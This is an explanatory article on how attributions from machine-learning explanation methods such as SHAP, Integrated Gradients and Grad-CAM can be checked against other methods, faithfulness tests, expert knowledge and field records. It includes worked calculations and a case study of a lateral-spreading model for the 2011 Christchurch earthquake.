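# Checking explanations of machine-learning predictions against expert knowledge and field evidence

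## What an explanation claims and what it can be checked against

Machine learning builds a predictive rule from examples. An engineer collects past cases, each with measurements and a known outcome, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a general-purpose formula until its outputs fit those outcomes. The resulting trained model takes the measurements for a new case (its inputs) and returns a prediction, such as the risk that a slope will fail or the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The formula may contain millions of adjusted numbers, or hundreds of decision trees added together, and reading through them rarely reveals why one prediction was high and another low.

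An explanation method takes a trained model and one of its predictions and produces an account of what drove that prediction. The account is usually an attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed. For images, software usually draws the attribution as a heatmap that shows which regions mattered. Engineers, forecasters and doctors then use the scores or heatmap to judge whether the model is working sensibly.

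An attribution is harder to check than a prediction. A forecaster can wait for the outcome and compare it with the prediction, but an attribution has no such outcome, and nobody knows the correct scores in advance. Researchers have to compare the attribution with something else, and what they learn depends on the comparison they choose.

### Five explanation methods

Write $f$ for the model, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the inputs of the case in hand and $f(x)$ for the prediction. Gradient saliency scores each input by the slope of the prediction with respect to it, that is, by how fast the prediction would move if that input changed a little:

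$$\text{Saliency}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Input×Gradient multiplies the slope by the input's own value:

$$\text{Input×Gradient}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this product is exactly what the input adds to the total. In any other model, the products together only approximate the difference between the prediction and what the model would return if every input were zero (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*).

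Slopes can mislead badly. Take a model with one input whose output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so saliency and Input×Gradient both give a score of zero, even though moving the input from 0 to 2 is what took the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used an example of this kind to motivate Integrated Gradients. Their method starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input with which the attribution compares the actual one (for images, often an all-black picture). It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

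$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's output at the baseline.

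SHAP averages an input's effect on the prediction over all combinations of the other inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is any subset of $N$ without input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known.

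*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces heatmaps from convolutional networks, the image models that pass a picture through successive layers of pattern detectors. It takes the grids of detector responses in the last such layer, weights each grid by the average slope of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. The grid is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, so the heatmap cannot show fine detail when stretched over the image. Setting negative values to zero also removes any region that counted against the class.

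The choice of baseline alone can change an attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, since only the second differs from its baseline value. (Input×Gradient gives both inputs 1, a total of 2 for a prediction of 1.) The model and prediction are the same in both Integrated Gradients calculations, and both calculations are correct. An attribution is therefore incomplete unless it states the baseline against which the contributions are measured.

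### A SHAP calculation by hand

SHAP is common in the earth sciences, so a worked example is useful. *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2024) gives one about lateral spreading, which happens when an earthquake makes wet soil behave like a liquid and the ground slides sideways. In the example, a model uses three factors to give each site a risk score from 0 to 100. The site is 150 metres from the river, the peak ground acceleration (a measure of how hard the ground shook) is 0.35 g, and the groundwater is 1.5 metres down. The model gives this site a score of 60.

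The calculation needs the expected score for every combination of known and unknown factors, which means eight scores for three factors. Software estimates each score by filling in the unknown factors with values sampled from the dataset and averaging the model's outputs.

| Factors known | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| River distance | 70 |
| Shaking | 5 |
| Groundwater | 20 |
| River distance and shaking | 50 |
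| River distance and groundwater | 45 |
| Shaking and groundwater | 40 |
| All three | 60 |

We then reveal the factors one at a time and record each change in the risk. If river distance comes first, the risk rises from 50 to 70 (+20). Adding shaking then lowers it to 50 (−20), and adding groundwater raises it to 60 (+10). The changes depend on the order, and the three factors have six possible orders.

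| Order of revealing | River distance | Shaking | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, shaking, groundwater | +20 | −20 | +10 |
| Distance, groundwater, shaking | +20 | +15 | −25 |
| Shaking, distance, groundwater | +45 | −45 | +10 |
| Shaking, groundwater, distance | +20 | −45 | +35 |
| Groundwater, distance, shaking | +25 | +15 | −30 |
| Groundwater, shaking, distance | +20 | +20 | −30 |
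| **Average (SHAP value)** | **+25** | **−10** | **−5** |

Each fraction in the formula is the share of the six orders in which a given case occurs. River distance comes first in two orders and last in two, so the change it makes in each of those positions has weight 1/3. It follows only shaking in one order and only groundwater in another, so each of those changes has weight 1/6. The weighted sum is 20/3 + 45/6 + 25/6 + 20/3 = 25.

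Each row adds up to 10, the distance from the starting value of 50 to the prediction of 60, so the averages must too (25 − 10 − 5 = 10). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that express a prediction as a sum of input scores, only the Shapley formula combines local accuracy with two other reasonable properties. A missing input gets a score of zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input's effect is at least as large in every combination of inputs.

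The −10 for shaking does not show that the model treats earthquakes as good for the ground, because the score is relative. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average value in the data. If the average site in the data shook at 0.45 g, a site at 0.35 g would get a negative score even from a model in which shaking raises the risk everywhere. The score also averages effects that differ widely. Shaking changes the expected risk by −45 when nothing else is known and by +20 when groundwater is known. Comparing the model with engineering knowledge requires those separate figures, or a plot of the score against the strength of shaking across many sites.

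An "unknown" input can also be handled in more than one way. The software can fill in an unknown groundwater depth with values from any site in the data, or only with values typical of sites 150 metres from the river. Sarpong and Commey note that the two procedures agree only when the inputs are independent, and natural measurements seldom are. Filling in from any site can create combinations that never occur, so the scores partly reflect how the model behaves on impossible sites. Filling in from similar sites avoids this, but one input can then be credited for information that another carries. Specialists still disagree about which to prefer. Lundberg and Lee's proof does not resolve the disagreement, because it applies only after $v(S)$ has been defined.

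### Faithfulness and plausibility

People want two things from an explanation: faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model used, and plausibility, which is how well it matches what a knowledgeable person expects. They often check for one while believing they have checked for the other.

A single flawed model can show that whether an explanation is faithful to the model is a separate question from whether it looks right to an expert. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes an image classifier that separates sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the background of the picture. This is a shortcut, an input pattern that predicts the label in the data without being a cause or sign of the disease. A heatmap that highlights the background is faithful to the model,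 but any radiologist would find it absurd. If a different explanation method produced a heatmap that highlighted the tumour for the same classifier, the radiologist would be satisfied but misled about how the model makes its predictions.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe systems that are always at risk of giving plausible but unfaithful explanations. Some developers add a second component that writes out reasons for the model's decision, and they train it on reasons that people wrote. The component learns to produce convincing text, but nothing in its training makes that text reflect how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in some settings. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the reasons given with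 it for the model's real ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. Nor, in their view, do better decisions by users show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was chosen at random.

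They also argue for assessing how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simple enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails.

Lago and colleagues recommend testing plausibility before faithfulness (which they call fidelity), partly to spare experts from reviewing poor explanations. But the heatmap that exposed the background shortcut would fail a plausibility test, so a strict screen would discard the most informative explanation anyone had produced of that classifier.

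### Four comparisons

Researchers can check an attribution against four things. The easiest to obtain is another explanation of the same prediction. This comparison tests whether two procedures give similar scores, which they need not do. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1, while the Shapley formula splits it evenly. Both results follow from the methods' definitions, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a baseline and the other choices that define them.

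A researcher can also change the inputs and see how the model's prediction changes. This tests faithfulness, which is whether the prediction depended on the inputs that the explanation scored highly. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only those inputs and measures how far the model's score drops. A small drop suggests that the explanation is faithful. Comprehensiveness removes those inputs instead, so a larger drop is better. A third test, infidelity, makes many changes to the input, uses the attribution to calculate how much each should move the prediction, and averages the squared differences between the calculated and actual changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

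The eight expected risks from the lateral-spreading example contain such a reversal, if withholding a factor counts as removing it. Suppose one explanation identifies shaking as the factor that mattered and a rival identifies groundwater. With only shaking known, the risk is 5, a drop of 55 from the full score of 60. With only groundwater known, it is 20, a drop of 40, so sufficiency favours groundwater. Removing shaking leaves 45, a drop of 15, and removing groundwater leaves 50, a drop of 10, so comprehensiveness favours shaking. "This factor mattered" can mean that the factor was enough to produce the score by itself, which sufficiency tests, or that the score would have been different without it, which comprehensiveness tests. Shanklin and colleagues argue that whoever picks a test has to justify the choice by how people will use the explanation.

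Tests of this type can mislead because an image with patches blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's score may fall for that reason alone. Higgs and colleagues raise the equivalent problem for weather models, where temperature, pressure and wind constrain one another, so changing only one can produce an atmosphere that could not exist.

Most people who say that an explanation makes sense are comparing it with expert knowledge. They are judging whether the inputs that seem to drive the model are the ones specialists would expect, with effects in the expected direction. The knowledge can be a ranking of factors, an outline that a radiologist has drawn on an image, or a calculation from physical laws. It has to describe the same kind of quantity as the attribution. A forecaster's list of the factors that matter most over a whole winter does not show which of them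 mattered on a particular day, and a physical calculation of how sensitive a storm is to humidity can be used to check saliency but not SHAP. Even a good match establishes only that the explanation is plausible. Higgs and colleagues observe that an explanation can agree with a scientist's prior understanding and still miss how the model reached its prediction.

The last comparison is with events, to check whether the relation the model relies on holds in the world. A case record documents one event, such as an investigated landslide or a diagnosed patient, and an inventory catalogues many, such as all the mapped landslides in a region. Experiments go further, because the researcher intervenes and observes the result. No explanation method can establish on its own that the relation holds, because an attribution describes the model. Sarpong and Commey stress that an attribution amounts to a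 causal effect only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and the data rarely meet. For example, a researcher can test whether groundwater affects a slope by pumping water out of the ground, but changing the groundwater figure in a spreadsheet tests only the model.

Reference evidence is anything outside the model and the explanation method that an explanation can be compared with, such as expert judgements, physical calculations, records and experiments.

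### Where a mismatch can come from

Suppose an engineer expects strong shaking to raise the risk of ground failure, but the attribution for shaking is negative at a strongly shaken site. The mismatch alone does not show what is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that would distinguish between errors in the attribution method, errors in the model, and artefacts of altering the data. Comparing an attribution with reference evidence has the same difficulty, and the reference evidence may also be wrong.

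The explanation method may be at fault. The baseline may not suit the question, the slope may be zero where the model's output has levelled off, or the calculation may have used combinations of inputs that never occur. A researcher can recompute the attribution with a different baseline, or test the method on a model whose workings are known, such as a small decision tree. If the negative score disappears under a more suitable baseline, it gives the engineer no reason to doubt the model.

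If the score holds up, the model may in fact lower its prediction as shaking increases. The direct check is to raise the shaking value within a realistic range, hold the other inputs at values that could occur with it, and see whether the prediction falls. If it does, the attribution was faithful and the model has learned a relation that contradicts engineering knowledge, which is the mismatch explanation methods are meant to find.

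An odd relation in the model often reflects an odd pattern in the data. For example, the most strongly shaken sites in the sample may all stand on firm, high ground, so that strong shaking goes with little damage. Measurements can also be wrong. Hsiao and colleagues traced some failed predictions at Christchurch to distances measured to the main river when a smaller stream was closer. A shortcut involves both the data, which contain a misleading pattern, and the model, which uses it. The remedy helps to identify the source of a mismatch. If correcting or extending the data and retraining would remove the mismatch, the problem began in the data.

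Finally, the expert or the record may be wrong or may not cover the case. Experts hold general expectations that fail at particular sites, and they disagree with each other. Records conflict too, as two surveys of ground damage did at Christchurch. Other references are sound but too narrow. One way to grade heatmaps is to draw a box around the object in a photograph and measure how much of the attribution falls inside it. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. By this measure, the attribution on the leaf is an error. But an object's surroundings may well contribute to the prediction, and if they do, the heatmap is right about the model and the box is the wrong reference.

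An explanation that agrees with expert knowledge should be checked as carefully as one that disagrees, because a fault in the explanation method can hide a fault in the model. For example, if the method tends to highlight the middle of any image, its heatmap may match the radiologist's outline of the tumour even though the classifier depends on background text.

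## Why agreement between explanation methods proves little

Running a second explanation method is the easiest of the four comparisons, since the software is free and no radiologist or survey of ground damage is needed. But two matching attributions are not independent evidence, because both methods are applied to the same model, often with nearly the same arithmetic.

### How often methods disagree

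*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022; final journal version 2024) gave the problem its name. Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees came from the companies' explainable machine learning groups and mailing lists, so they probably used these methods more than most data scientists do.

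Nearly all of them (24) thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared directly. They looked instead at which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Take the $k$ inputs with the largest scores, ignoring sign, in explanations $A$ and $B$, and call these sets $T_k(A)$ and $T_k(B)$. Top-$k$ feature agreement is the share of inputs that appear in both:

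$$\text{Feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared input only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if its score has the same sign in both. Here is an invented loan decision with $k = 3$:

| Position | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income, +0.5 | Income, +0.6 |
| 2 | Debt, −0.4 | Age, −0.3 |
| 3 | Age, +0.2 | Debt, −0.2 |

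Both lists contain the same three inputs, so feature agreement is 1. Only income keeps its position, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only age changes sign, so sign agreement is 2/3.

Krishna and colleagues applied these and some related measures to two tables of personal data, a collection of news sentences and a large set of photographs. One table held seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, with a risk category from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that rates how likely someone is to reoffend. The other described 1,000 loan applicants. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. The six explanation methods were gradient saliency, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, KernelSHAP and LIME. SmoothGrad averages the saliency of many slightly noisy copies of the input. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values from a sample of input combinations. LIME fits a small linear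 model to the predictions for altered copies of the input.

For the neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse on the news sentences, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 over the top 11 words. On photographs, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, while the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the picture, had a correlation of 0.90.

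An agreement score is hard to interpret without the score expected by chance. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues found higher feature agreement than rank agreement, but much of that difference comes from how the two measures are calculated. They compared the top five of seven inputs, and any two such lists must share at least three. Two random lists share 25/7 inputs on average, a feature agreement of 0.71, while two random orderings have an average rank agreement of only 0.14. The study treated scores below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, so two methods could exceed that threshold with feature agreement barely above chance.

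Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people, about half of them from the original interviews, to choose between conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Input×Gradient 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and in another 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. They could have given these reasons before seeing the explanations. In another 32%, they said that one explanation fitted intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

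Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no clear way to settle the disagreements, and 14% proposed a measure such as faithfulness. The paper's much-quoted finding that 86% of practitioners rely on ad hoc rules or are unsure therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Some language researchers had already gone further and judged explanations by how well they agreed with other methods. Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that set how strongly it draws on each word. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued against treating them as explanations, partly because they correlated poorly with other methods' rankings. Other researchers then modified the attention mechanism and cited higher correlations as evidence that the explanations were better.

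*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether any explanation method should be the standard. It compared five methods on 500 texts from each of five datasets, using Kendall's tau. This is the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.27, so about 63% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was 0.43 for an older recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer.

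Neely and colleagues argued that agreement between explanation methods doesn't measure their quality, because a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour and several different rankings may be equally faithful. If two words contradict each other, for example, there may be no single answer to which is more important. On this view, the methods' disagreement about DistilBERT doesn't imply that at most one of them is nearly right.

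The six methods in the 2022 study all date from 2017 or earlier, and later work has focused on why they disagree. Krishna and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed that the methods all approximate the model with a linear function but use different neighbourhoods of the input and different measures of error.

### Different answers that are all correct

In suitable units, the force of wind on a wall is $f = x_1^2 x_2$, where $x_1$ is the wind speed and $x_2$ is the wall's area. Suppose both variables equal 1 and both have a baseline of zero.

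The slopes at (1, 1) are $2x_1x_2 = 2$ for speed and $x_1^2 = 1$ for area. Input×Gradient multiplies each by an input of 1, so its scores are 2 and 1. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, they are $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$, so the averages are

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{3}$$

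To calculate the Shapley values, we set any missing input to its baseline of zero. There is no force unless both wind and a wall are present. Whichever input is added second therefore contributes the whole force of 1, and each is second in one of the two possible orders.

| Method | Wind speed | Wall area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
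| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three rows are correct. The first is useful to an engineer worried about slightly stronger gusts, because 1% more wind speed adds about 2% to the force, while 1% more area adds 1%. The second divides up the force as speed and area grow together from zero. The third gives speed and area equal credit because there is no force if either is zero. Which input matters more depends on which of these measures is used.

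### Identical answers that mislead

Suppose an electricity company predicts demand as $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is ice-cream sales and $x_2$ is the number of offices open, both in convenient units. When $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 5$, the prediction is 17. The slopes are 3 and 1 everywhere, so with a zero baseline, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients both give 12 and 5. The Shapley values are also 12 and 5, because each input adds the same amount whether or not the other is already counted.

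All three methods agree exactly, and all describe the model accurately. But the model relies on ice-cream sales only because it wasn't given the temperature. Hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and the use of air conditioning, so closing every ice-cream kiosk in the city would save almost no electricity. Adding more explanation methods would not reveal this.

The fault in this case lies in the model that all the methods explain. The COMPAS data raise a similar problem because the category in the table is the COMPAS algorithm's own rating. A model trained on that category learns to imitate COMPAS. Even if every method agreed, the explanations could show only what drives the imitation, which may differ from what leads people to reoffend. Six explanation methods have also failed together on medical models.

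Two models can make the same prediction but have different explanations, and comparing explanation methods on only one model won't reveal this. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three highest-scoring inputs differed, and 8.0% had none in common. In one census example, a person's sex could appear among the top three for logistic regression but not for a set of decision trees with the same prediction. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag the first model and pass the second, even if many methods agreed on each model's explanation.

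Methods can also agree because they share mathematics. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction backwards through a network one layer at a time. Sarpong and Commey note that its basic version reduces to Input×Gradient in networks of a common type (ReLU units with no constant terms), so running both on such a network repeats the same calculation.

Partial overlap between methods also raises their agreement, but by less. Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between saliency and SmoothGrad, and between Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, but much less between the two pairs. Neely and colleagues left closely related methods out of their averages for this reason. On film reviews with DistilBERT, Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.55 with Grad-SHAP, which is based on it, and 0.14 with DeepLIFT, which is not. Methods with similar names don't always agree, though,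 since Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP had an average correlation of only 0.28.

Methods can also agree because they all test the model on the same unrealistic inputs. Suppose two thermometers stand side by side and always give the same reading, recorded as degrees above normal. A model that has learned $11x_1 - 10x_2$ predicts exactly as well as one that has learned $x_1$. On a day one degree above normal, both predict 1. For the first model, all three methods with a zero baseline give the thermometers scores of 11 and −10. Those scores describe what would happen if the thermometers gave different readings, but their readings are always the same.

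SHAP gives a different result if the software fills in an unknown reading only with values that fit the known one. Each thermometer's reading then determines the other's, so each gets 1/2. Of the four calculations, only this one disagrees with the others, and only this one stays within the data. *GRANITE* (2026) shows in a similar example that correlated inputs can produce this kind of disagreement even when the model contains no interactions. LIME and KernelSHAP both score a photograph by altering the same regions, which may also explain some of the 0.90 correlation between them, but Krishna and colleagues did not test that.

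### Training a model until its explanations agree

Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed what a neural network minimises during training. To the usual penalty for wrong predictions they added a second penalty, which grows as the scores from saliency and Integrated Gradients become less correlated:

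$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{disagreement}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ on California housing data, the share of input pairs that saliency and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, it rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, raising agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

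A network trained for consensus might learn to make its explanations agree by making them meaningless. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random inputs with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME put a random input among its top five in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training, so the explanations could still separate useful inputs from noise. But the test doesn't cover proxies such as ice-cream sales, which do predict demand, and nothing in the added penalty would stop a network from relying on them.

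The training also pushed the networks towards linear behaviour, for which the methods give the same explanations. Linearity cannot fully explain the increased agreement, because networks made more linear in another way showed almost no gain. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus does not make a model inherently more interpretable. They argue for it on practical grounds, because an analyst's choice of method matters less if the methods agree.

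### When a second explanation helps

A second method is still worth running, mainly because disagreement can be a useful warning. With exact calculations and a shared zero baseline, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values must coincide for a linear model. If they differ, the model is not linear: some input's effect bends, or depends on another input, and one score per input is hiding it. The analyst should then plot how the prediction changes as the inputs vary. (If the scores are estimates from random samples, it is worth repeating the calculation with more samples first.)

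Comparison is also more informative when the correct answer is known. Neely and colleagues accept rank correlation as a test when there is a true ranking to compare with. Simulated systems can supply a known reference. For example, researchers have compared three families of methods on the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection.

The case for relying on agreement is strongest when there is no known correct explanation to check against. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses such a problem. Software had split a language model's internal activity into 16,384 components, and three other language models had each written a short description of the kind of text that activates each component. Because these explanations are written descriptions, the findings carry over to attributions only by analogy. The DECODE system groups the phrases that the descriptions share and displays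 them beside passages that activate the component. Three experts used it for about two hours each to decide which descriptions were sound.

All three experts mainly used the shared phrases to work out what a component represented. They judged clear components confidently from the consensus alone, but treated it as a hypothesis to test when a component was unclear. One expert, who could find no pattern in a set of passages, reread them with the shared phrase "careful examination of records" in mind, found several mismatches and rejected the descriptions.

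Another expert read the shared phrases before the passages. For one component the phrase was "missing", and the expert looked for that pattern, found few matches and marked the descriptions as faulty. The expert reversed the decision after noticing that the passages expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". This happened with two more components. The shared phrase "missing" was accurate, but reading it first had narrowed what the expert looked for. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring and recommend that people study the evidence and form their own view before they see any consensus. The two experts who worked in that order did not have this problem. Three people are a small sample, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

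Kim and colleagues also measured the gain from combining the experts' judgements. They scored the judgements against labels that one of the researchers had prepared with help from a language model, so the standard was useful but not independent. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the experts scored between 0.37 and 0.41 individually and 0.62 together. Most of the gain came from replacing automatic labels with ones a person had assigned after inspection, which added a net 158 correct labels. Majority voting added a net 9, but only 33 components had labels from more than one expert.

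### Measures of faithfulness disagree too

Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests instead of agreement, and two practitioners in Krishna's study also wanted to settle disputes with a measure such as faithfulness. Using such measures at least involves examining the model, but two measures can rank different explanations higher, as they did for the lateral-spreading site, and even a single measure can reverse its ranking.

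Sarpong and Commey point out that infidelity, the average squared error in predicting the effect of changed inputs, is a different test for each choice of changes. The table shows the infidelity of the three attributions of the wind force, first when speed, area or both drop to zero, and then when either one falls by 0.01.

| Attribution | Error when inputs drop to zero | Error when an input falls by 0.01 |
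|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient (2, 1) | 1.67 | 0.000000005 |
| Integrated Gradients (2/3, 1/3) | 0.185 | 0.000110 |
| Shapley values (1/2, 1/2) | 0.167 | 0.000124 |

Lower numbers are better, so the ranking of the methods reverses completely between the two columns. Shapley values rank first in one and last in the other, even though both columns use the same formula and the model's workings are fully known.

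Measures can share techniques with the explanation methods they evaluate, just as those methods can share techniques with one another. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that faithfulness measures ranked image explanation methods differently, and it attributed much of the disagreement to occlusion, a method that covers patches of an image and records how the prediction changes. One of the measures also works by altering patches, as occlusion does. Measures with similar designs also tended to produce similar rankings, so reporting three of them may provide little more evidence than reporting one.

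*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines the same difficulty for tabular data. The difficulty also arises with explanations that language models write. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness measures to such explanations on a question-answering dataset. The measures gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average across four models, close to the 50% expected if each result were decided by a coin toss.

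Shanklin and colleagues trace these conflicts to choices that "faithful" leaves open: which altered inputs to try, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Their test case was the US rule that lenders must tell people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. They examined a bank's proposal to select those reasons with a version of SHAP, and found that the legal setting supported some of the bank's choices and left others unresolved.

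## Christchurch 2011: explanations of ground failure checked against site records

On 22 February 2011 a magnitude 6.2 earthquake shook Christchurch, New Zealand, and the ground beside the Avon River slid towards the water. *Assessment of Empirical Lateral Spreading Displacement Models* describes four areas along the river where the ground moved between 0.5 and 2 metres and the movement extended from 100 to more than 600 metres inland. Satellites, inspectors and drilling crews recorded the effects in unusual detail, so researchers could compare a model's explanations with what happened at individual sites.

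### What engineers expect

Loose sand carries weight through the contacts between its grains. Shaking packs the grains closer together, and if water fills the gaps and cannot drain in time, its pressure rises until the grains lose contact. The sand then behaves like a dense liquid, a change engineers call liquefaction. *On the Use of Machine Learning Techniques to Predict Lateral Spreading Displacement* (Rathje and Durante, 2020) explains that lateral spreading, in which liquefied ground moves sideways, needs a gentle slope or an open bank nearby.

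Engineers therefore expect more spreading where shaking is strong, because it raises the water pressure further. They also expect more where groundwater is shallow, because more of the soil is wet enough to liquefy, and near a river, because the bank leaves the soil free to move. They expect less in clay and dense sand, which resist liquefaction.

Field evidence from Christchurch supports the expectation about shaking. Bowen, Jacka and colleagues (2012), in *Lateral spreading in the Canterbury earthquakes*, compared two sites in the suburb of Avondale at similar distances from the river. An earlier earthquake, in September 2010, had shaken both at about 0.19 g, and the February earthquake shook them at about 0.37 g. The site with loose sand spread both times. The site with denser sand liquefied both times but spread only in February. Its soil and riverbank were much the same on both occasions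 while the shaking roughly doubled, which makes this close to an experiment. (It is not a perfect one, since the first earthquake may have altered the ground.)

### The 2024 model and its explanations

Hsiao and colleagues trained their 2024 model on 6,505 sites from the February earthquake. Satellite images taken before and after it showed how far each site had moved. They counted a site as having spread if it moved more than 0.3 metres, because they could not distinguish smaller movements from none. Of the sites, 42% met that threshold. The model's inputs were distance to the river, groundwater depth, peak ground acceleration (the measure of shaking), elevation and slope. The model was gradient-boosted, which means it adds together decision trees, each built to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.

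The model classified 84.21% of 975 test sites correctly, compared with 57% for predicting "no spreading" everywhere. The test sites were a random sample from the same city and earthquake as the training sites, so many probably had training sites close by. The accuracy therefore mostly measures how well the model predicts spreading between known sites in this one earthquake.

The SHAP scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of spreading, where zero means a 50% chance. The model's output for a site is its average output, −0.369, plus the site's scores. Site 1138 is 6 metres from the river, with groundwater about a metre down. Its scores bring the total to 2.603, or a 93.1% chance of spreading, and the site moved 0.941 metres.

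Across all sites, the scores for distance and groundwater depth matched what engineers expect. Distances under 175 metres scored above +2, and those over 1.71 kilometres scored below −2. Shallow groundwater raised the prediction and deep groundwater lowered it. Shaking had the largest average effect of the five inputs, but its scores were the opposite of what engineers expect. Shaking of 0.376 g at site 3781, which is weak for this dataset, scored +1.29, while strong shaking of 0.532 g at site 170 scored −2.05. The model predicted both sites correctly, so checking only its predictions there would not have revealed the problem.

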